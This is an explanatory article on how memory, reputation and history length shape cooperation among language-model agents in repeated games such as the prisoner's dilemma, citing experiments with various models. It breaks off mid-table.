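# Reputation, memory of past interactions, and their effects on cooperation and opinion among language-model agents

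## Language-model agents, their memory and the games they play

A language-model agent is a language model that a program prompts repeatedly to act in an environment, for instance by choosing a move in a game or sending a message to another agent. Researchers now put such agents into groups and let them interact over many rounds. What an agent does in a round depends partly on what it can see of earlier ones, including how its partner behaved, what others reported about that partner, and which opinions it stated itself. Research on memory and reputation examines how these records change the agents' willingness to cooperate and the opinions they end up holding. Most of the concepts come from game theory and evolutionary biology, where researchers developed them for humans and other animals, but the way the agents remember is specific to language models.

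### Memory as text

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each way of continuing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as p_θ(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the continuation and θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so engineers call it stateless. An earlier event can affect the output only if x contains a record of it, and x has a maximum length, called the context window. The *Guide* gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whose window holds 128,000 tokens (a token is roughly four characters), while a typical book has about 670,000.

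The model keeps no memory between turns, so chat software sends it the whole conversation each time, though users don't see this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, states this rule and adds that developers may make up the model's earlier replies. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short while, but the model itself still keeps nothing. This is useful for experiments, because a researcher can give one copy of an agent an invented past in which its partner always cheated, give another copy a past in which the partner never did, and hold everything else equal. Any difference in what the two copies do is past-dependent adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes from the visible record while the weights stay the same.

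The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "nonparametric" memory, which developers store outside the model as text, graphs or databases, from "parametric" memory, which is held in the model's weights, in add-on modules or in cached internal states. Nonparametric memory is easier to inspect, correct and delete, but it works only as well as the choices about what to store and retrieve. Experiments on cooperation mostly use its simplest form, text in the prompt.

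An invented example shows what that text does. Without history, a prompt might run:

> You and Player 7 each choose A or B. If both choose A, you get 2 points each. If both choose B, you get 1 point each. If one chooses A and the other B, the one who chose B gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Which do you choose?

With history, the program inserts a few lines before the final question:

> Round 1: you chose A, Player 7 chose A.
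> Round 2: you chose A, Player 7 chose B.
> Round 3: you chose B, Player 7 chose B.

An agent given the first prompt has no record of the other player, even if the two have already played a thousand rounds. The inserted lines are a verbatim log. A summary of the same rounds could be "Player 7 chose A once in three rounds". A reflection, which the agent writes for its own later use, might be "Player 7 took advantage of me, so I should be careful", and a score might be "1 out of 3". These forms keep different information. For example, the log shows that Player 7 stopped choosing A while its partner was still choosing it, which the score leaves out.

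The prompts in real experiments are similar. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to get agents to cooperate, labels the moves A0 and A1 so that no loaded word reveals the game. Its prompts list the outcomes of the last three rounds. The number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides is its history length, which is three here.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed agents the same history as either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Most of the shifts in cooperation rates were under ten percentage points. This is reassuring about formatting, but it is little evidence about the effect of summaries that leave things out, since all four versions kept the full history.

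### Two social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the invented prompt above uses, with A for cooperating and B for defecting. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
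|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns you 3 points instead of 2 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever your partner does. But if you both reason this way, you each earn 1 point instead of the 2 you would each have earned by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

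A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since either player could go from 2 points to 3 by defecting. A stable outcome is therefore not necessarily a good one. When Tewolde and colleagues had recent models play such games once, nearly all of them defected.

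In the second game, the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, where b is greater than c. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses the version in which both players decide at the same time. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −c and the defector gets b.

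With b = 2 and c = 1, adding one point to every payoff in the donation game gives the table above. This prisoner's dilemma is therefore a donation game in which a player who helps gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. Not every prisoner's dilemma reduces in this way. Ye and colleagues use the popular payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, where defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no single value of c fits both cases. LaPorte and colleagues point out that when the reduction works, a player's total over many rounds depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on when.

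The game also has a one-sided form, in which one player is the donor, the other only receives, and bystanders watch. Researchers use it to model indirect reciprocity, which means treating someone according to how they treated others. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how the bystanders revise the donor's reputation after each decision, and that reputation can matter when the donor later needs help. The one-sided form is useful because each act is evidence about only one player.

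### Playing more than once

The argument for defection covers a single round. Repeating the game changes the argument, provided the players do not know which round is the last. If they do know, both defect in the last round because it is the same as a one-off game. Neither then has any future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

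To avoid this, experimenters let chance decide when the game ends. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds. John Nash had already noticed, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, that a fixed chance of ending amounts to discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate. A point earned t rounds from now is worth δ^t of a point now, because δ^t is the probability that the game lasts that long.

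With this one can work out when cooperation pays. Suppose both players follow a strategy known as GRIM: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 3 points at once and 1 point in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

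At δ = 0.8 the two sides equal 10 and 7. The same steps give δ ≥ c/b for the donation game, so cooperation is easier to sustain when the helper gives up little relative to what the recipient gains, or when the players are likely to meet again.

The calculation makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but mutual defection in every round is one too, because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than to defect as well. Tewolde and colleagues note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all the arrangements they study. Theory therefore does not settle what a given group of agents will do, so experiments are needed to find out. GRIM also requires a player to know what its partner did earlier, and a language-model agent has this information only if the program puts it in the prompt.

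The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents choose the cooperative action. A rate of 0.5 across a population could mean that every agent alternates, or that half the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. Studies also record choices differently. Ye and colleagues ask for an action and count an answer as defection if the program still cannot read it after one retry. In *CoopEval*, the agent states a probability for each action and the software uses these to pick one at random. Small gaps between rates from different studies are therefore hard to interpret.

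### Opinions

A record of the past can change agents' opinions as well as their cooperation. Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a population shift as its members influence one another. In the language-model version, each agent starts with a stance, often a position on a numbered scale, and states it again after exchanging messages with other agents. After some rounds, the researcher checks whether the population has converged, split into camps or stayed the same. Here too, the prompt contains whatever the agent knows of the past, which may include its own earlier statements. Formal models of opinion change use arithmetic instead of messages. In some simulations described as opinion dynamics, agents cannot revise their opinions at all. Ye and colleagues gave 100 agents fixed views on AI regulation, on a five-point scale, and measured who replied to or reposted whom. Their results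 concern the formation of echo chambers.

### Stand-ins for people and systems in their own right

Researchers study these populations for two quite different reasons, and a single experiment can look relevant to both.

Researchers study groups of language-model agents partly to learn about people. Social scientists have long built agent-based models, computer simulations that show how a crowd behaves when many simple agents follow rules. These models were a standard way to study opinion dynamics well before language models. Their weak point was that somebody had to write the rules by hand. In an early survey, *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) argued that language models could replace these rules because they respond to situations that nobody has scripted, talk to one another and can play people in different roles. In simulations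 that use language models, an agent typically gets a persona, such as a short biography with political views.

The other reason is that companies are deploying language-model agents that will deal with one another whether or not they resemble people. Tewolde and colleagues write with this in mind, citing commerce between agents and financial trading. They give their agents no biography and instruct them only to maximise their own points.

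Using agents to support a claim about people requires a comparison with people, and the results should hold under changes that no human would care about. Ye and colleagues told pairs of agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and varied only whether these instructions were written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of about 77 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 36 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 1. A simulation this sensitive to the layout of its instructions seems unlikely to establish much about human cooperation.

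If the subject is the agents themselves, the same result is a finding about GPT-5.2 that a firm building on that model would want to know. Ye and colleagues leave systems built to complete tasks outside their argument. The gap between models still weakens any general statement about "language-model agents" that is based on one model. Experiments in which agents play for points without a persona are evidence mainly about AI systems, but only weak evidence about deployed ones, because a two-move game is very different from negotiating a contract or sharing a code base. Simulations of citizens debating policy are evidence about people to the extent that someone has checked the results against real people.

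### The AI Village

The AI Village is a useful case of agents working over a long period. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. The agents come from competing companies, and each has its own computer with internet access. They share a group chat and pursue goals set by the organisers, such as organising an event or running a merchandise shop. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), she reports that it grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. She calls it closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. It can show what happens in such a population, but it can rarely establish the cause.

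The AI Village's memory system also works by putting text in the prompt, but on a larger scale. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each prompt contains basic instructions, the agent's own memory file and the most recent events. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to note down whatever it wants to keep. The note goes at the end of the file, and a new session begins without anything the agent left out. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The file persists from one goal to the next, so an agent can in principle keep an impression of a colleague for months.

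In practice, agents lose information from their memory. Binksmith mentions an agent that stopped recording that it had a Twitter account and never posted again. Kozobarich describes a subtler loss, where a conclusion such as "I verified this" remains after several rounds of summarising but the doubts about it disappear. In later sessions the agent treats the conclusion as settled, and other agents may build on it. The same might happen to a judgement about another agent's reliability.

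A line kept in the memory file may also have no effect. In May 2026 the organisers gave the agents a day to improve their own memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary by a Claude model, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 found it had sent duplicate feedback even though its file contained a rule to check the log for its own earlier messages first. The agent concluded that "Rules in memory don't run themselves", and several of the agents spent the day turning such rules into checklists and scripts.

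## Adapting to what a partner did before

Suppose an agent cooperates for six rounds, its partner then defects, and the agent defects in the next round. It may have reacted to the defection, or it may have been about to defect anyway. To find out, a researcher can compare copies of the agent that have different records, as described earlier. Let r stand for the rules of the game and h for the record of earlier rounds, so that the prompt contains both. Past-dependent adaptation then means that

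p_θ(cooperate | r, h) ≠ p_θ(cooperate | r, h′)

for two records h and h′, while the rules r and the weights θ stay the same. This is a weak condition. Any difference counts, including one that costs the agent points.

A population's past can also shape its behaviour without agents adapting to what their partners did. Training changes θ, so the agent would behave differently even with an empty record. Selection replaces agents that have low payoffs with copies of agents that have higher ones, so a population can become less cooperative without any single agent changing what it does. Copying successful peers does change individual agents, but in response to others' payoffs rather than a partner's actions. An agent with a fixed disposition can also look responsive by coincidence, because two agents that always cooperate leave the same record as two agents that would each retaliate at the first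 defection.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *Shall We Team Up*, calling cooperation spontaneous only if it grew out of the interaction so far, rather than from training or instructions. In one of their games, 24 GPT-4 agents each picked a number, and all agents tied for the winning number earned a dollar, so agents benefited from agreeing. Without instructions to cooperate, the spread of the picks shrank as the agents had more rounds of discussion beforehand. With such instructions, it fell to zero after one round. Comparing results across different amounts of prior interaction distinguishes spontaneous from instructed cooperation, which a final cooperation rate would not do.

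### Strategies that look back one round

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. Its simplest form uses only the previous round, which has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the agent's own move comes first. A last-round strategy gives a probability of cooperating after each outcome, written (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), and a probability of cooperating on the opening move. The strategies below all open with cooperation. Their definitions come from *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026).

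| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the partner's last move |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until someone defects, then never again |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat a move that paid well, otherwise switch |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defect only after cooperating with a defector |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q | Tit-for-tat, but overlook a defection with small probability q |

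GRIM defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. Its own defection therefore triggers the next one, so it needs a memory of only one round to keep defecting permanently.

These strategies differ most visibly after a mistake. Mistakes occur in experiments, for instance when a program records an unreadable answer as a defection. Suppose agents A and B play the same strategy and cooperate for four rounds, then A defects by accident in round 5. Each cell gives A's move, then B's.

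| Round | Tit-for-tat | GRIM | Win-stay, lose-shift | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 6 | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| 7 | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 8 | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, D |

If A defects while B cooperates, two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting forever, because each copies the other's last move. At the payoffs used earlier (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner), each averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2. A pair playing GRIM drops to 1 point each per round and stays there.

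Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after the accident. In round 5, A earns 3 points and so repeats D, while B earns 0 and switches to D. In round 6, each earns only 1 point and switches back to C, so cooperation resumes in round 7. The pair earns 3 points fewer in total than it would have without the accident. But win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so a partner who always defects can exploit it in every second round.

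Forgiver gets stuck in the same alternation as tit-for-tat. Its extra tolerance helps only if both agents defect in the same round. Generous tit-for-tat eventually escapes the alternation because, in each round, the agent whose partner just defected still cooperates with probability q.

### How models react to a defection

Early findings on how forgiving language models are differed considerably. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with the full history in the prompt. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which matches the GRIM strategy. The result largely held when the researchers relabelled or reordered the options, changed the currency, or added either of two cover stories. When they told GPT-4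 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

GPT-4's behaviour did depend on its partner's record, but it gave one defection more weight than any amount of later cooperation. This was not simply a failure to adapt, because the prompt stated the number of rounds, and the standard argument recommends defecting throughout when the last round is known.

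Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The prompts showed the last ten rounds. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually, and it still cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds against opponents that mostly defected. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more forgiving than people as long as the opponent defects in fewer than 30% of rounds.

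The comparison with people is weak because the human figures come from earlier experiments with other opponents. A random opponent never reacts to what the agent does, so constant defection earns the most points however often the opponent cooperates. Adapting to its opponents therefore lowered Llama 2's score, while Llama 3, which seems uncooperative by comparison, came closer to the maximum. All of these models are obsolete, and the two studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

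Both had to infer a strategy from played games, and a game in which DC never occurs gives no information about p_DC. Pal and colleagues instead described each possible previous round to the model and asked for its next move. Only the reported outcome and its points changed between prompts, so this is close to a direct test of the definition above. They asked 50 times per situation, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The table gives the number of cooperative answers.

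| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models, each at least a generation old, adapted to past play. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them never cooperated after cooperating with a defector. They differed in the other two columns, after defecting against a cooperator and after mutual defection, which determine whether a pair recovers from a mistake. If one treats the counts as probabilities, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Forgiver and take turns defecting forever after a single accidental defection, while two copies of GPT-4o play GRIM and never cooperate again. Two copies of GPT-5 have a 46% chance each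 round of both defecting, after which both return to cooperation. The Llama pair has about a 25% chance each round of returning to mutual cooperation.

A single added sentence can change these profiles. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 defected in all 250 answers, so its behaviour no longer depended on the previous round. But GPT-5 kept cooperating in the first round and after mutual cooperation. Experiments that tell agents to maximise their points, as *CoopEval* does, may therefore understate how much the same models reciprocate without that instruction.

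Theory also predicts less cooperation when the game is likely to end soon. As the stated continuation probability fell from 0.99 to 0.5, Gemini's cooperative openings dropped from 49 to 10 out of 50, and GPT-5 cooperated less often after DC and DD. Claude's answers did not change. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models' cooperation rates also hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating.

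*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 somewhat newer models in ten-round games with a known end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 83.6% and 0.3%, respectively. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%), so its partner's behavior could make little difference.

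Knowing which model an agent uses is not enough to predict how it will reciprocate. In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), which is hard to reconcile with Pal and colleagues' results for the same model. Affonso pooled ten kinds of game and used a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and either difference might explain the conflict. The rates also come from actual play, where a partner often defects after the agent does, so they reflect the agent's habits as well as its reactions to the partner.

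### High cooperation with little adaptation

Pal and colleagues also let their models play each other for at least ten rounds. Every pair cooperated in every round. Nobody could have distinguished Claude's Forgiver strategy from GPT-4o's GRIM, or either from an agent that always cooperates, based on these games alone.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what everyone else put in. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with probability p.

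If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/2. A group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing below that level of risk and reach the target exactly above it. A group of identical agents that contributes 20 units each at every level of risk will therefore look highly cooperative, and at high risk it will also seem to have chosen its strategy well.

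Four of the five models behaved much like this when playing copies of themselves. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and their contributions differed by at most 0.2 units between low and high risk. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

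A flat line does not prove that the agents ignored the risk, because a very cautious player might prefer to keep 20 units for certain even when the catastrophe is unlikely. Huynh and colleagues therefore looked at two situations in which no degree of caution can justify a contribution. The first is p = 0, where there is no catastrophe to prevent. The second is when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. To create the second situation, they put one model in a group with five scripted partners, who either all gave 0 every round or all gave 4. When the partners give 4, the pool is full after six rounds without any help from the model. When they give 0, the target is out of reach by then unless the model has given the maximum every time.

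The table shows how many units each model gave away in these situations. The second column gives the results with an added opening that describes a paid experiment in which only the player's own payoff matters.

| Model | No risk | No risk, own payoff as stated goal | Settled, partners gave 0 | Settled, partners gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
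| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna limited its contributions without being given a goal. Stating the goal brought Claude's and Gemini's contributions close to zero when there was no risk, but they still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%. The prompt's wording is also relevant, since the standard version mentioned a "climate account" and hinted at an equal split. But removing the hint did not reduce any model's contributions, and most models still contributed at zero risk when the wording was neutral.

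The agents did adapt, if adaptation means responding to the record, although the paper's title suggests that they did not adapt at all. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped or nearly stopped contributing once the record showed that it was pointless. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner accounted for 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with fixed-amount partners. The level of risk accounted for at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type, whereas it would have accounted for half for an agent that maximised its payoff. These agents responded to their partners but mostly ignored the level of risk, and their responses were often poor. Qwen gave more to partners who gave nothing than to generous ones. The models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in each of those the best play happened to be the equal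 split.

Qwen also had a fixed habit that could be mistaken for a last-minute decision to exploit the others. It usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and it skipped that last payment just as often when the group needed it as when the group did not. The habit hurt mixed groups. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it.

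Some of the waste may come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed the contributions but not the running total. The models are less likely to have misunderstood the payoffs. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the better-paying strategy and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same. Akata and colleagues had found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in GPT-4, using a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner's moves from round 5 onwards but kept choosing the place it preferred. It began to alternate only when the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing.

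Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) switched an opponent's strategy partway through a prisoner's dilemma, and the models responded within a few rounds. This is good evidence of adaptation, because models with a fixed disposition would not respond to the switch. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents chose levels of risk alone and then with a partner. The agents took some account of the partner's preferences but, unlike the people, showed no detectable tendency to return a partner's concessions.

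### Selection, copying and group rules

Past earnings can also affect which agents remain in a population. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed games. Agents occasionally switched to the model used by another agent, and were more likely to switch if that agent earned more. The models themselves never changed. In a population of six, which is a single group, this process favoured Qwen. An agent that contributes less than the others in its group keeps more, whatever happens to the pool, so Qwen gained an advantage over its group by skipping payments. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the simulation picked a model at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, selection favoured Gemini and its equal split at moderate and high risk.

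Language-model agents can also learn through the prompt from peers with higher payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents share a stock of fish that regrows after each round, but more slowly when little is left. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and must eat a fixed amount to survive. Agents get no payoff table, so they have to work out the consequences of their choices from what happens. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another.

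Past experience passes between agents in two ways. In the first, an agent's prompt describes what a few randomly chosen peers did and how well they fared, so the agent can imitate the successful ones. In the second, each agent proposes a rule for the group in plain language, all of them vote, and the winning rule goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. Neither is direct reciprocity. An agent may fish less because the group voted for restraint, even if it doesn't know how any particular neighbour has treated it.

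Gupta and colleagues removed peer learning, voting, or both to separate their effects, and measured how long a group lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50 rounds. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only peer learning lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. Voting alone worked particularly well in groups that started with selfish instructions. Those groups lasted 38.2 rounds, and voting alone sometimes worked better for them than voting and peer learning together.

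The likely reason is that the agent earning the most in the short run may be the one overfishing, so imitation spreads the behaviour that destroys the stock. The same conflict between relative earnings and group success favoured Qwen in the small population. However, the experiment did not track who imitated whom, and each condition had only ten runs. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for groups of the other models tested.

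## How the length of memory changes cooperation

An agent that cannot see earlier rounds cannot reciprocate. As *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains, players without memory can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with the same probability in every round. If neither player sees the past, neither can influence what the other does later, so repetition gives no reason to cooperate, however likely the game is to continue. Giving agents some memory should therefore raise cooperation, but a long memory might lower it, because old defections stay visible and may keep provoking retaliation.

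A simple invented rule shows both effects. Suppose an agent cooperates if its partner cooperated in at least half of the last n rounds. With n = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and one accidental defection starts an endless alternation. With n = 2 or more, a single accident after a clean record provokes no retaliation at all. Now suppose the pair is stuck in mutual defection, and one agent decides to cooperate until the other responds. The partner responds only when half of its window shows cooperation, which takes n/2 rounds if n is even. That is one round for n = 2 but 40 rounds for n = 80. At the payoffs used earlier, the agent earns 0 points instead of 1 while it waits and 2 instead of 1 afterwards. The attempt is worthwhile when

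2δ^(n/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), that is, when δ^(n/2) ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8 this holds for windows of up to six rounds, and at δ = 0.99 for up to 136. Under this rule, a longer memory makes cooperation more stable but harder to restore once lost.

Theoretical models disagree about whether longer memory increases cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), longer memory promotes cooperation in infinitely repeated games without errors, and strategies with longer memory become more effective as the continuation probability rises. In the simulations in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), longer memory raised cooperation only among strategies that respond to the order of a partner's moves, not among those that just count them. Two cooperative moves followed by a defection give the same count as a defection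 followed by two cooperative moves, but only the second sequence looks like a partner making amends. By contrast, in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012), where agents on a network learn about others' conduct from their own experience and their neighbours', societies with strongly limited memory cooperate more.

All three are models of which strategies succeed or spread, so they provide little evidence about what a particular student or language model will do with a longer record.

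### People with up to four rounds of memory

Experimenters cannot make people forget, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, hid players' identities and controlled how much of their shared history they saw. In the experiment, 368 students in groups of eight played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the example above. In each round, each student played a random member of the group without learning who it was. The screen showed only what the two had done in their last L meetings with each other, and L ranged from 0 to 4 depending on the group.

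Cooperation started at about 50% in every group. It fell to about 10% in the group without a history and eventually rose above 50% in all the others. Over the last 70 rounds, it was highest, at about 60%, in the group that remembered two meetings. The difference between that group and the one that remembered four meetings was statistically significant but not large.

Most of the students, 70 to 80%, usually followed the majority rule described above. Those who saw nothing but mutual cooperation were less likely to defect if the record was longer. Those who saw nothing but defection were more likely to try cooperating again if the record covered one meeting than if it covered two to four. Ma and colleagues combined these tendencies in a formula for the probability that a student of this type cooperates with another:

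P = (m/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where m is the number of remembered meetings in which the partner cooperated, α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. If the partner always cooperated, the formula gives 91% for two remembered meetings and 99% for four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it gives 80% and 76%. A longer record helps a good relationship and slightly hurts a doubtful one, and with these values the balance is best at two meetings. Ma and colleagues chose α and σ to match the cooperation rates in the same experiment, so the formula summarises their data and does not test the explanation independently. Nor does the experiment say anything about memories longer than four meetings.

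### Seven models with up to 80 rounds of history

Language-model agents can have far longer records, which they see verbatim. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with histories of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Copies of the same model played one another in four games, with three runs per setting. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its long-run total payoff and to reason in writing before choosing.

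One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one point into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. A contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, but everyone ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both get the lower claim, and the player who made it takes 2 more points from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, player 1 can invest and player 2 can share the returns. If both do, they get 10 points each, but if player 2 keeps the returns, it gets 20 and player 1 gets nothing. Without an investment, they get 4 each, or 6 and 2 if player 2 had chosen to share.

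According to the agents' prompts, each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, which implies an average of 100 rounds per game. Liu and colleagues set a maximum of 500 rounds and describe the games as lasting that long. Their averages therefore give more weight to late rounds, when a pair may have been stuck in defection for a long time, than they would if game lengths followed the stated odds.

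The table shows the cooperation rates, in percent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
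| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

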